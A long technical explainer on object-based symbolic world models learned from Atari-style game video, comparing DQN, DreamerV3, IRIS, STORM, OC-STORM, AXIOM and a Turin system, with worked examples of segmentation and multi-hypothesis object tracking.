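# Object-based symbolic world models learned from game video, and what they make inspectable

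## Background on game agents, world models and objects

An object-based symbolic world model is a computer program's description of how an environment behaves, written as a list of objects and a set of rules that a person can read. Researchers build these models from video of simple games, often starting with Pong. In the Atari version, the player moves the right paddle, the computer moves the left, and a ball travels between them. The first side to reach 21 points wins.

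A single frame of this game can be represented as pixels. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes an Atari frame as 210 pixels high and 160 wide, with a palette of 128 colours. That makes 33,600 pixels, none of which is labelled "ball" or "wall".

A world model can also represent a game as a list of objects. *Beyond the Black Box* (Cardone, Ghisolfo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Politecnico di Torino whose model of Pong has seven objects: one ball, two paddles and four walls. The system keeps an object record for each one, with its identifier, class, position, velocity, size and recent events. For example, the ball's record might be object 4, class 2, position (80, 12), velocity (1, 1), size 2 by 2, last event "contact top". The full list of records at one moment is the symbolic state, which replaces the image.

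The list omits the frame's colour and texture but includes the ball's velocity, which a still image does not contain. The system can only determine velocity by following the ball through earlier frames. Most game-playing agents never produce such a list.

### From pixels to action values

The best-known of these agents is the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, which Mnih and colleagues introduced at DeepMind. It is end-to-end, meaning that one trained network maps pixels to actions. DQN converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks it and crops it to a square of 84 by 84 pixels. The network's input is a stack of the four most recent squares, which gives it some information about movement. Layers of small filters pass over the stack, a further layer combines their outputs, and the last layer gives one number for each action. Pong has six actions (stay, up and down, each with or without the fire button),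 so the network returns six numbers. The agent takes the action with the largest number, except when it occasionally makes a random move to explore.

Each number is a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward after that action, with later rewards counting for less. If the discount is 0.99 per step, a point that is certain to arrive in ten steps, with nothing after it, is worth about 0.90 now. Training uses stored moments of play. Each holds the frames s, the action a, the reward r and the frames that followed, s′. The training procedure adjusts the weights to shrink the squared gap between Q(s, a) and the target

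r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount and the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent at the next step. With this one design the 2013 network beat all earlier methods on six of seven Atari games, and a human expert on three.

The outputs of a DQN are clear, since they are amounts of expected reward, but everything between the pixels and those outputs is opaque. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints code for a somewhat larger version of the network, which has about 1.7 million weights with six actions, none of which anyone assigned to the ball. A DQN also has no world model, the part of a system that predicts what happens next given the present state and an action, which is why Mnih and colleagues call their method "model-free". It therefore has no output that shows, for example, where the agent expects the ball to be in ten frames.

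### World models in a learned code

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in their survey *World Models*, write a world model as a probability distribution,

p(next state, next observation, reward | state, action).

The formula does not specify what a "state" consists of. In a latent world model, the state is a learned vector or code with no assigned meaning. Research on Atari games repeatedly uses three such models for comparison.

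Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe DreamerV3 in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. At every step, an encoder turns the frame into a code, which for images usually consists of 32 choices, each among 32 options. A recurrent network keeps a running summary, computed from the previous summary, code and action. A predictor estimates the new code from this summary alone, and training pulls the estimate towards the code that the encoder produces from the frame. Other outputs predict the reward and whether the game continues. A decoder redraws the frame, which forces the code to keep enough information to reconstruct it. Two further networks, one that chooses actions and one that judges them, then learn from imagined sequences of codes and never work on images.

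Here the state itself is opaque. No one chose what option 17 in the fifth place of the code stands for. Training produced it because it helped redraw frames and predict codes, and a second training run would very likely produce a different code.

*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduces IRIS, which compresses each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512. The encoder produces 16 vectors and replaces each with the index of the nearest entry in a learned table. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then takes the tokens and actions so far and predicts the next 16 tokens one after another, along with the reward and whether the game ends. Micheli and colleagues call the code "a symbolic language of its own", but its symbols are discrete tokens that have no assigned meanings. In the game Alien,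 the 16 tokens often failed to capture the player's character. No token indicated the loss, which the researchers found by comparing the redrawn frames with the real ones. With 64 tokens per frame, the redrawn frames included the character.

STORM (Zhang et al., 2023) combines a DreamerV3-style code with a transformer. Its state is unlabelled, and because it predicts from a sequence of earlier codes, there is also no single place where it stores, for example, how a ball bounces off a paddle.

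This makes errors in such a model hard to find. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, reproduced five agents of this kind, including DreamerV3 and STORM but not IRIS. They froze each world model and trained a new player entirely inside it. In the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21, the original STORM agent scored 18.7 and the new player scored −21.0. The original DreamerV3 agent scored −5.5 and its new player scored −20.9. In video generated by the frozen models, balls vanished or turned around for no reason. The researchers suggest that during ordinary training, a world model only needs to be roughly accurate near the agent's current play, because new experience keeps correcting it. Their test only partly supported this idea.

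Each agent had a single training run, so the exact scores are not very reliable, but the gap itself looks reliable. Four agents were tested on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows an agent 100,000 actions per game (about two hours of play), and for each of them the gap appeared in at least 22 games. Micheli and colleagues show IRIS reproducing a Pong rally pixel for pixel from two real frames and the true actions, but they picked that one rally as an illustration. In both cases, the inspection consisted of watching the pictures.

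### Object-centric and symbolic

One suspected cause of the vanishing balls is their small size, since a model that learns by redrawing whole frames gains little from getting a few pixels right. When Lu and colleagues added a penalty for errors inside the ball's outline, players trained in the frozen models did better for four of the five designs, though none came near 21. A more thorough remedy is to make the state object-centric, which means dividing it into slots that each describe one object, so that the ball has its own slot.

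Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) added object representations to STORM in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. A person marks the important objects in a few frames (6 to 12, for example). In Pong, these are the ball and the two paddles. A ready-made segmentation network then tracks the objects and produces one vector for each, with 256 or 2,048 numbers depending on the network. The world model compresses each vector into a discrete code and predicts how these codes and a code for the whole image change. The resulting system, OC-STORM, scored 21 in Pong, compared with 18 for plain STORM under the same settings.

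A person can tell which slot belongs to the ball because someone marked it, but none of the numbers in the slot is labelled "height" or "speed". One of the researchers' two segmentation networks led to weaker play, and they suggest that its vectors "may lose positional and global context". They had to infer from game scores whether an object's vector included its position, whereas an object record has a position field that can be read directly.

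A symbolic state is one whose parts have an explicit, readable meaning. OC-STORM is object-centric but not symbolic. The tokens in IRIS are not symbolic either, even though they are discrete.

| System | What stands for one moment of Pong | Divided by object | Readable parts of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Activations in the network's layers | No | None |
| DreamerV3 | 32 choices among 32 options, plus a recurrent summary | No | None |
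| IRIS | 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512 | No | None |
| STORM | A code like DreamerV3's, read with earlier codes | No | None |
| OC-STORM | Three object codes, plus a code for the image | Yes | Which slot is which object |
| Turin system | Seven object records | Yes | All fields |

### Readable by construction or explained afterwards

The Turin system's model of Pong contains this line for the ball:

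contact bottom → vy[i+1] = −1 · vy[i] + 0

The line means that when the ball touches something below it, its vertical velocity changes sign in the next frame. It is a rule, a stored statement that a given event changes a given property of an object in a given way. The model uses this rule to produce its prediction, so without it the predicted ball would keep moving down. A model is readable by construction when the rules that produce its predictions can be read directly in this way.

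An explanation made after training is separate from the network it describes. A researcher leaves the network unchanged and adds a description, such as a heat map of influential pixels or a probe (a small model that tries to recover, for example, the ball's position from the activations). This description may be wrong without affecting how the network plays. A decoder's pictures are an intermediate case, because they come from the trained model itself and show what it predicts, but not what led to the prediction.

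A readable rule can still be wrong. In arcade Pong, the angle of the bounce depends on which part of the paddle the ball hits, and a rule that only flips a sign can't represent that, but a reader can spot the omission. Ghisolfo (2026), in *Design and Development of a Framework for Extracting Interpretable Symbolic Knowledge*, a master's thesis on the Turin system, goes further and claims that the opacity of pixel-based agents and their fragility when a game changes slightly are at root the same problem. That seems too strong, since a readable rule can fail when the game changes, and an unreadable network could in principle cope.

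### Core knowledge as built-in assumptions

A program that starts from unlabelled shapes needs criteria for what counts as an object. Cardone and colleagues take theirs from core knowledge theory, a proposal in developmental psychology by Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler that humans start life with a few systems for representing the physical and social world. Four of its principles matter here. Cohesion means that an object holds together and moves as a whole. Continuity means that it follows an unbroken path. Contact means that objects affect one another when they touch. Agency distinguishes things that act from things that are only pushed.

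The programmers built these assumptions into the Turin system, so it does not have to learn them from the video. The system rejects interpretations of the video that violate cohesion or continuity, and it looks for the causes of a change among events such as collisions. To handle agency, it identifies the object the player controls and compares what happened with a null-action prediction, which is the model's prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing. The assumptions greatly reduce the learning needed in games that follow them, but they are a problem in games that do not. In Asteroids, for example, a ship that leaves one side of the screen reappears on the other, which violates continuity.

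### Real Atari games and remakes

Most of the DQN and world-model results above come from the Arcade Learning Environment, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues described in 2013. It runs real Atari 2600 games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The agent gets the screen, the score and the set of possible actions, but not the emulator's internal state. Mnih and colleagues stress that they tested their agents on the unmodified games.

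For the Turin experiments, Cardone and colleagues wrote simplified, deterministic remakes of Pong and Arkanoid (a relative of Breakout), the latter with 24 bricks. Programmers who write their own game can produce any number of frames with every pixel correctly labelled. They can just as easily enlarge the ball or change the layout for a perturbation test, in which the game changes after training and the agent is not retrained. But a remake contains only what its programmers thought to include, and a result on it is weak evidence of how the agent would do on the original cartridge. This literature uses "Atari-style" for both remakes and originals, so it helps to check which kind of game a score comes from.

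### From video to action in four stages

Systems that learn a readable model from game video have to solve much the same problems in much the same order. The first is segmentation, in which a perception front end turns each frame into patches. These are connected regions with a position, a shape and a size but no name or history. In the current Turin system, a neural network does the segmentation, after being trained on labelled frames and then frozen.

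Tracking links patches across successive frames into lasting objects and fills in the objects' records. The links are often ambiguous, as when two similar shapes cross, so the Turin system maintains several hypotheses at once. Each hypothesis is a complete interpretation of the video, with its own objects and rules.

In the third stage, the system searches the records for regular connections between events and changes, writes them as rules, and groups objects into classes if they vary in the same properties and follow the same rules. Designs differ most at this stage. AXIOM, which also learns games object by object, stores what it learns as small motion models, while PoE-World stores it as pieces of program code.

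The last step is choosing an action. Cardone and colleagues flatten the symbolic state into a row of numbers and feed it to a DQN, whose weights are the only ones that change while the agent learns to play. A person can therefore read the input to each decision and the rules that predict its effects, but a trained network again chooses the action.

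## Segmenting a frame into candidate objects

The first stage segments a frame into patches. Later stages work only from these patches, not the pixels, so segmentation mistakes carry over to the rest of the system. If segmentation misses the ball in every frame, the system has no record of the ball and cannot learn a rule about it. Segmentation methods differ mostly in how much a person has to specify beforehand about the game's contents, which affects what it means to say that a system "discovered" an object.

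### Classical image processing

The first version of the Turin system segmented frames with OpenCV, a free library of image-processing routines, and had no neural network. Calabrese, Quer and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Towards an Evolutionary Approach for Exploting Core Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* on two recorded videos each of Pong and Arkanoid, between 2,335 and 12,082 frames long. They don't list the OpenCV routines they used. A common method for games with a plain background is to mark every pixel whose colour differs from the background and then join marked pixels that touch. Each connected region becomes a patch, and its outermost pixels give its position, width and height.

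This method needs no labelled frames. A person sets the background colour and perhaps a minimum size, but does not have to specify that the game contains a ball. Calabrese and colleagues needed 3 patches to describe Pong without the net and 10 with it, so the net's white stripes account for seven. They needed 26 for Arkanoid.

The net also caused the clearest failure. The ball disappeared from the analysis whenever it touched one of the net's stripes, probably because the two had similar colours and their pixels joined into a single region. The rule learner then added a rule for the ball's disappearance, which fit the patches even though the ball does not disappear there in the game. In Arkanoid, the segmentation produced blocks that did not exist, which vanished when the ball reached them but never made it bounce. These made up most of a class that the researchers called "misc".

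Rounding positions to whole pixels can also make steady motion look uneven. If a ball moves 1.4 pixels per frame, its rounded positions are 0, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7, so it seems to move by 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1 pixels. Calabrese and colleagues assume that an object keeps a constant velocity unless something acts on it, and they measure speed over a longer gap. In this example, 7 pixels in five frames gives the correct 1.4. They also check that the positions in between fit this speed, since a bounce within the gap would make the average wrong.

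### The U-Net

For the 2026 system, Cardone and colleagues replaced OpenCV with a U-Net, a type of network first developed for medical images. It takes a whole frame and returns a class for every pixel.

The first half of the network, the encoder, has three blocks. Each block applies two layers of 3-by-3 filters, then halves the width and height by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Ghisolfo reports 64, 128 and 256 filter outputs, or channels, in the three blocks and 512 in the "bottleneck" after them. At the bottleneck, each cell of the grid corresponds to a square of about 8 by 8 pixels in the frame. A ball of 2 by 2 pixels fills a sixteenth of that square, so the grid shows only roughly where the ball is.

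The decoder then enlarges the grid in three steps. At each step, a skip connection copies the encoder's output at the same scale and places it alongside the decoder's own. This lets the decoder combine the coarse grid, which covers more of the scene, with the finer one, which still has sharp edges. A final layer gives every pixel one score per class, and the pixel is assigned the highest-scoring class.

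The network needs a lot of supervision, but the labels cost little. A program generates the training frames, so it can also supply the correct class of every pixel: ball, paddle, brick or background. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average over all pixels of

−log p(correct class),

where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Training stops once the loss on held-out frames no longer improves.

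Cardone and colleagues describe the result only as "sufficient accuracy to sustain stable object tracking". Ghisolfo names two measures, pixel accuracy and mean intersection over union, but reports no value for either in her section on the segmentation results. The choice of measure matters a great deal for small objects. If an Atari-sized frame of 33,600 pixels contains only a ball of 2 by 2 pixels, a network that labels everything as background misses the ball but has a pixel accuracy of 99.99%. Intersection over union is calculated for each class by dividing the number of pixels that belong to it in both the prediction and the truth by the number that belong to it in either. The ball scores 0, so the mean over the two classes is about 50%.

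Ghisolfo reports that early attempts to pass the masks straight to the symbolic module failed because small artefacts and missed detections broke up the objects' histories. She therefore added a refinement script that finds the connected regions within each class, gives each one an identifier and corrects its shape using the known dimensions of the game's objects. For example, it fills in a brick's missing corner pixel. It also smooths malformed outlines and removes stray specks. The output for each frame is a structured record of the objects' positions, sizes and hitboxes, and of general values such as the score.

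This repair works because the researchers wrote the game and know the size of everything in it. With an unfamiliar game, someone would have to measure the objects first. Ghisolfo calls this part of the system a "placeholder" for perception.

The agent's results in the games are weak evidence of how well the U-Net works. According to Ghisolfo, the test environments exposed "structured state variables rather than raw pixel observations", so the agent could get the ball's position from the simulator. This also weakens one of the robustness claims. Cardone and colleagues report that changing the objects' colours had no effect on play, because their extractor uses physical attributes, not colour values. But if the agent's state came from the simulator, the test did not involve the U-Net, which takes colour values as input and could well put a brick in a new colour in the wrong class.

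### Whether the patches are anonymous

Cardone and colleagues call their patches "anonymous", and Ghisolfo writes that the system starts without predefined object categories. This is accurate for the later stages, because Ghisolfo says the symbolic module does not receive the class labels as supervision.

By that point, however, the labels have already helped determine which patches exist. If a ball touches a brick of the same colour, the OpenCV recipe merges the two, whereas a well-trained U-Net keeps them apart by putting them in different classes. The refinement step also depends on the class, since the script can only restore a brick's missing corner if it treats the shape as a brick. After refinement, all bricks should be the same size, which makes them easier for a later stage to group.

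The U-Net and the OpenCV recipe differ most clearly in how they handle unexpected objects. In the arcade version of Arkanoid, for example, some bricks release capsules that the player can catch. A U-Net with four classes, none of them for capsules, has to assign a capsule's pixels to one of the four. If it labels them as background, the capsule never reaches the symbolic module. The OpenCV recipe would still turn the capsule into a patch.

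So the patches are unlabeled for the rule learner, though not for the system as a whole. The Turin system learns how its objects behave, but its programmers specified the kinds of objects in advance.

### AXIOM's slot mixture model

AXIOM finds objects without labels and without a neural network. As *AXIOM* (2025) explains, the system turns each pixel into a token of five numbers, two for its position and three for its colour. The slot mixture model explains them with K slots, each of which corresponds to a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution around a centre. For pixel n, the likelihood is

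p(yₙ | slots, zₙ) = ∏ₖ N(yₙ; mₖ, Vₖ)^(zₙₖ).

Here yₙ is the token, and mₖ contains the position and colour of slot k. Vₖ contains five variances, two for the slot's horizontal and vertical extent and three for how much its colour may vary. The indicator zₙₖ is 1 for the slot the pixel belongs to and 0 for all others, so the product reduces to a single Gaussian.

The system does not know the indicators in advance and has to estimate them. For each pixel, it computes every slot's responsibility,

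rₙₖ = πₖ N(yₙ; mₖ, Vₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(yₙ; mⱼ, Vⱼ),

where πₖ is the share of pixels that slot k usually explains. (The full method averages over its uncertainty about these quantities.) It then updates each slot by combining the prediction from the previous frame with the pixels in the new one, weighted by their responsibilities.

A small example shows how position and colour compete. Suppose one slot describes a yellow ball at horizontal position 0 and another describes a green paddle at 0.4. Both are at the same height and explain equal shares of the pixels. Yellow is (1, 1, 0) in red, green and blue, and green is (0, 1, 0), so the two colours differ only in red. Let the variance be 0.01 for each position coordinate and 0.04 for each colour. For each slot, D is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by its variance. Since everything else cancels, the ball's responsibility is

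e^(−D_ball/2) / (e^(−D_ball/2) + e^(−D_paddle/2)).

| Pixel | Horizontal position | Red | D for the ball | D for the paddle | Ball's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, inside the ball | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 39.44 | 1.00 |
| Green, inside the paddle | 0.42 | 0.0 | 42.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Green, near the ball's centre | 0.05 | 0.0 | 25.25 | 12.25 | 0.00 |
| Mixed colour, halfway between | 0.20 | 0.6 | 8.00 | 13.00 | 0.92 |

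The third pixel is much closer to the ball, but it is assigned to the paddle because of its colour. The fourth is equally far from both, and it is assigned mostly to the ball because it is slightly yellower.

Now suppose a blue pixel appears at position −0.5, at the same height. It fits neither slot, with D at 100 for the ball and 131 for the paddle. With these variances, the logarithm of a slot's density is about 4.8 − D/2, so the pixel's best value, from the ball slot, is about −45. The other four pixels all have best values above −2. AXIOM compares these values with a threshold. If the threshold is −10, the blue pixel falls below it, and AXIOM creates a third slot centred on that pixel. It then recomputes the responsibilities and looks for the pixel with the lowest best value. It stops when every pixel is above the threshold or when it reaches a fixed limit on the number of steps. A higher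 threshold produces more slots.

The output is a set of slots with readable positions, colours and extents. No one labels the objects, but the researchers choose the threshold, the maximum number of slots and the form of the Gaussians. *AXIOM* acknowledges that such built-in assumptions are "engineered rather than discovered autonomously".

The tests also suited this design. The researchers built ten games, called Gameworld 10k, in which every object has a single colour, because they wanted to study how the system learns movement and control, not how it segments difficult images. They leave Atari to future work. The results therefore show that the mixture model is good enough for clean, flat shapes, which is also where the OpenCV recipe would be most likely to work.

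### A pretrained segmenter with a few marked frames

OC-STORM uses a pretrained segmentation network and a few frames in which a person has marked the objects. Such networks generally store features of the marked regions and search each new frame for pixels with similar features. They can track sprites that were not in their training data because that data covered a wide range of objects.

Segmenting a new game takes the user little work. The total supervision is much larger because the pretrained network learned from a great many masks, but that training is already done and applies to every game.

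OC-STORM also has no slot for anything the person didn't mark, although its separate code for the whole image may capture some of it. Marking the ball and two paddles in Pong is easy, but Arkanoid is more awkward. Its 24 identical bricks would need either 24 slots or one slot for the whole wall, and with one slot the model could not easily represent which bricks remain. The vectors have no labelled position field, so a person who wants to know where the ball is has to go back to the mask.

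### Object positions from the console's memory

OCAtari, a library that Quentin Delfosse and colleagues released in 2023, can avoid segmentation. The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, which must hold the ball's coordinates during a game of Pong. OCAtari's memory-based mode reads the relevant bytes from the emulator and converts them into a list of objects with names and screen positions. A second, vision-based mode looks for objects in the image using colours and screen regions that programmers specified for each game.

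The memory-based mode needs no training data, but someone has to work out which bytes matter in each game. It also gives the agent information that Mnih and colleagues withheld from theirs, so its scores are not directly comparable with scores from pixels. A similar caveat applies to the Turin agent when it took its state from the simulator. Researchers studying rules or planning have good reason to work this way, as long as they don't present the result as learning from video.

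The front ends also treat an object that nobody planned for very differently.

| Front end | What a person supplies | Output | An object nobody planned for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV recipe | Background colour, size limits | Unnamed patches | Becomes a patch |
| Turin U-Net | A class for every pixel of the generated frames, and object dimensions | Patches, after the script removes the class | Falls into one of the four classes |
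| AXIOM | Threshold, maximum number of slots | Slots with position, colour and extent | Gets a new slot |
| OC-STORM | A few marked frames, plus a pretrained network | One vector per marked object | Has no slot of its own |
| OCAtari, memory-based | A decoding of each game's memory | Named objects with positions | Absent until someone adds it |

### Texture, overlap and tiny objects

Real Atari games are visually more complex than the games in most of these tests. On a plain background, the OpenCV recipe can segment a sprite with several colours as one object, because all its pixels differ from the background and are connected. A patterned background is a serious problem for the recipe, because every part of the pattern can become a separate patch. AXIOM has trouble with both multicoloured sprites and patterned backgrounds. Each of its slots has one average colour, so a character with a red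 shirt and blue trousers will probably take up two slots, and a detailed background could take up many more. A U-Net can learn textures if its training frames contain them. The pretrained segmenter should be the least affected, because it has learned from a wide variety of images.

Overlap is difficult for every method that works from a single image. In the AXIOM example, if the ball and paddle had the same colour, only position would separate them, and the pixel halfway between would be split evenly. The OpenCV recipe would merge them into one object. The U-Net can separate a ball from a brick, but two touching bricks belong to the same class, so the search for connected regions could return one large brick unless the known dimensions help to divide it. When one object completely hides another, no segmentation of that frame can recover the hidden object, and the system has to rely on earlier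 frames. The console's memory may still contain the hidden object's position.

The U-Net is weak on tiny objects because its loss is averaged over all pixels, so a four-pixel ball contributes very little to it. World models that learn by redrawing whole frames have the same weakness. AXIOM creates a slot whenever a single pixel fits the existing slots badly enough, so it is unlikely to miss a small ball in a distinct colour, but one stray pixel can also produce a slot. With OpenCV, a size limit that removes specks may also remove the ball.

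Most of these expectations are based on how the methods work, not on measurements. Neither the Turin group nor AXIOM's researchers tested their front ends on original Atari frames, and game scores are a poor substitute because an agent can lose for many reasons besides poor segmentation. A fairly simple direct test would be to use OCAtari to read the ball's position from the game's memory and count how often each front end places a patch there.

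## Tracking objects without identity labels

Even a flawless front end returns a new list of patches for every frame, and the list for frame 10 doesn't show which patch was the ball in frame 9. A tracker has to link the patches across frames. Without these links, the system can't build object records, because velocity, events and rules all come from comparing one object at different moments.

There are 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³², ways to pair the 30 patches in one frame of Arkanoid with the 30 in the next. Nearly all of these pairings would require bricks to jump across the screen, so the principle of continuity rules them out. The hard cases are the few moments when objects touch, overlap, vanish or look alike.

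### Matching patches to predictions

Mongardi's 2025 master's thesis, *Inferring Complex Dynamics through Core Knowledge*, gives the most detailed account of the Turin tracker. Ghisolfo adopted the tracker with minimal changes, and Cardone and colleagues describe the same method.

In the first frame, the tracker creates one object for each patch. In each later frame, it predicts how each object will behave by applying the rules of the object's class to its current position and velocity. It then matches the new patches to the objects by proximity, shape and consistency with the predicted behaviour.

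Suppose the ball measures 2 by 2 pixels and is at (80, 12) with a velocity of (1, 1), where vertical positions increase downwards. Its predicted position in the next frame is (81, 13). If a 2-by-2 patch appears there, Mongardi calls the match a perfect assignment. If the only similar patch nearby is at (81, 11), the tracker can still link it to the ball. This is a possible assignment with an unexpected change, here a reversed vertical velocity. If no patch is plausible, there is no direct assignment, and the ball may have vanished or gone behind something. A patch that doesn't match any object's prediction also starts without an assignment, since it could be a new object or an old one coming back.

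The rules in turn make tracking easier. Once the system has learned that the ball reverses when it touches something below it, it predicts (81, 11), and the bounce becomes a perfect assignment. In a 1,501-frame game of Arkanoid, Mongardi found that the predictions matched the patches from frame 348 onwards. However, a wrong rule produces wrong predictions, which could lead to wrong links.

Mongardi doesn't specify how close a match has to be. The threshold probably made little difference in these tests, since the ball usually moved one pixel per frame along each axis and the patches came straight from the simulator, without noise. The tracker found 5 objects in an 804-frame video of a ball and four walls. In a 498-frame game of Arkanoid it found 30, the correct number for four walls, a ball, a paddle and 24 bricks. The simulator labeled each patch with the true name of its object. The tracker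 doesn't use these names, but the program prints them with the results, so a person can check whether a tracked object's history mixes patches from two different objects.

In Ghisolfo's version, it is less clear what the tracker has to infer. She writes that it receives no explicit information about identity, but her refinement script has already given each object in a frame an identifier, and the script's log includes object velocities. To get the velocities, the script must either compare frames, which is already a form of tracking, or take the values from the simulator. If the identifiers stay the same from frame to frame and the tracker reads them, much of the tracking is done before the tracker runs, but Ghisolfo does not say whether either is the case.

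### Uneven steps from whole pixels

Predicting an object's next position requires its velocity, and rounding positions to whole pixels distorts that velocity. A ball moving at a constant 1.4 pixels per frame appears at positions 0, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7. A tracker that compares neighbouring frames would record four false accelerations (+1, −1, +1 and −1). The rule learner would then search for causes of all four and might find some by coincidence.

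Calabrese and colleagues therefore use a longer gap, and the estimate depends on its length:

| Gap in frames | Distance in pixels | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 7 | 1.40 |

Rounding shifts each end of the gap by at most half a pixel, so an estimate over n frames is off by at most 1/n. Over five frames the error could reach 0.2. It is zero here only because the ball's true position after five frames is a whole number.

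Calabrese and colleagues check the positions in between, which catches bounces within the gap. Suppose the ball turns around after three frames, so that it appears at 0, 1, 3, 4, 3 and 1. Its average speed over the five frames is 0.2. At that speed the ball would not have got past position 1, but it reaches 4 in the video, so the estimate fails the check and the tracker has to use a shorter gap.

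Mongardi describes no equivalent step in the later tracker. His tests didn't need one, because the simulator moved the ball by whole pixels. If the ball had moved at 1.4 pixels per frame, the tracker could have mistaken every uneven step for a change in velocity, so his results are little evidence of how it would handle a ball moving at an arbitrary angle.

### Several hypotheses at once

A tracker that always commits to the most plausible link can't correct a mistaken link when later frames contradict it. The Turin tracker creates additional hypotheses when a change has more than one explanation. Mongardi calls these hypotheses "individuals", a term from evolutionary algorithms.

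In his 1,501-frame Arkanoid game, for example, there is one hypothesis at frame 0, with 30 objects. At frame 1 the ball has moved along both axes, and the movement on each axis has two possible explanations. Either the ball shifted once and will now stay where it is, or it acquired a velocity and will keep going. Combining these explanations across the two axes gives four hypotheses.

At frame 2 the ball moves again. Only the hypothesis with a new velocity on both axes predicted this, while the others need further unexplained shifts. Mongardi reports which hypothesis did best but not the scores. If each shift or new velocity counts as one unexplained change, the totals are:

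| Explanation of the ball's first step | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New velocity on both axes | 2 | 2 |
| New horizontal velocity, one vertical shift | 2 | 3 |
| One horizontal shift, new vertical velocity | 2 | 3 |
| One shift on each axis | 2 | 4 |

The three weaker hypotheses remain at frame 2 because this experiment used a one-frame grace period, and they are gone at frame 3.

The full score combines the number of unexplained changes, how well the objects fit their classes, and a penalty for complexity. Class fit includes whether properties that should be constant stay constant and how many of the changes the rules predict. The penalty increases with the number of distinct rules and classes. The system keeps every hypothesis tied for the best score. It marks the rest for removal and deletes them after the grace period, unless new frames improve their scores before then.

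The 2024 system had an explicit formula, but Mongardi's account does not give the weights of the three parts. This makes it hard to know, for example, how many unexplained changes must occur before the system adds a rule to explain them. A reader can inspect the final hypothesis but would need the code to work out why the system selected it over the others.

Pruning is essential because the numbers of hypotheses for separate ambiguities multiply. If two balls started moving in the same frame, there would be 16 hypotheses instead of 4, and with five balls there would be 1,024. Mongardi lists a "computational explosion" among the remaining risks. A shorter grace period limits the number of hypotheses but leaves less time to gather evidence.

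### A ball that passes behind a brick

Occlusion shows why that time matters. Suppose a ball moves right at 2 pixels per frame, passes behind a brick and is hidden for two frames. One hypothesis is that the same ball keeps moving while hidden, and the other is that it ceases to exist and a new ball appears on the far side. The table gives the running total of unexplained changes under each hypothesis, leaving out the other parts of the score.

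| Frame | Patch at | Same ball, hidden | Old ball gone, new ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | None | 1 (goes out of sight) | 1 (disappears) |
| 5 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 20 | 1 (appears where predicted) | 2 (new object appears) |
| 7 | 22 | 1 | 3 (new object starts moving) |

While the ball is out of sight, the two hypotheses are tied, so the system keeps both. At frame 6 the patch appears at 20, exactly where a ball that left position 14 at frame 3 should be. The new-ball hypothesis now ranks lower, and the system deletes it at frame 7, after a one-frame grace period.

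The outcome changes if the system has already learned a false rule that the ball disappears on contact. The disappearance at frame 4 then counts as explained, and the new-ball totals from frame 4 onwards become 0, 0, 1 and 2. The hidden-ball hypothesis is behind from frame 4, so a system with a one-frame grace period drops it at frame 5, before the ball comes back. A three-frame grace period would have kept it until frame 7, when it would have taken the lead. Keeping several hypotheses therefore helps only if the system keeps the right one until the evidence favours it.

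Mongardi ran one test of this kind. He made a brick intangible, so that the ball overlapped it, briefly vanished behind it, overlapped it again on the other side and continued on its way. The system created the rule

Contact → Overlap,

which stopped it from concluding that the ball had disappeared. Mongardi calls the heuristics "still immature" and says that such behaviour could benefit from more complex rules. One difficulty is that this rule does not specify what the ball touches. In a game with both solid and intangible bricks, it would conflict with the rule that the ball reverses on contact.

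Cardone and colleagues make the stronger claim that multi-hypothesis tracking keeps the system "robust against temporary occlusions". In their experiments, they vary the ball's size, the number of bricks, the colours and the game, but do not hide an object. The claim is plausible given how the method works, but the only evidence for it is one hand-made case with patches from a simulator.

### The net in Pong

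The 2024 system could not represent a ball that was temporarily out of sight, so it failed when the ball vanished at the net in Pong. Calabrese and colleagues attribute this failure to the lack of object permanence in their video analysis.

Their definitions included permanence only for static objects, which could disappear as long as they came back in the same position. A flickering stripe of the net would therefore have remained the same stripe, but the rule would not have covered a ball that reappeared somewhere else.

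Besides the false rule for the ball's disappearance, Calabrese and colleagues report a second false rule, that the ball bounces when it touches a stripe. They repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds and report that the runs converged to the same final score. Bad luck in the search therefore probably didn't cause the error, and further runs on the same patches could not have revealed it.

The later tracker could avoid this mistake by continuing to predict the ball's path while the ball has no patch, as in the brick example. Whether it would in practice is unknown, because the Pong game in Cardone and colleagues' experiments has no net. Even with a net, the U-Net might keep the ball visible by assigning the ball and net to different classes, and a success would then be stronger evidence of good segmentation than of good tracking.

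### Object types in AXIOM

AXIOM separates an object's type from its individual identity more explicitly. Its "identity mixture model", despite the name, infers only the type. As *AXIOM* explains, the model takes five numbers from each slot, three for colour (c) and two for horizontal and vertical extent (e), and treats each type as a Gaussian:

p(cₖ, eₖ | slot k has type j) = N(μⱼ, Σⱼ).

Here μⱼ is the typical colour and extent of type j, and Σⱼ describes how much they vary. AXIOM adds types the same way it adds slots, creating a new one when no existing type fits well enough. The five numbers exclude position, so two identical bricks at opposite ends of the screen have the same type.

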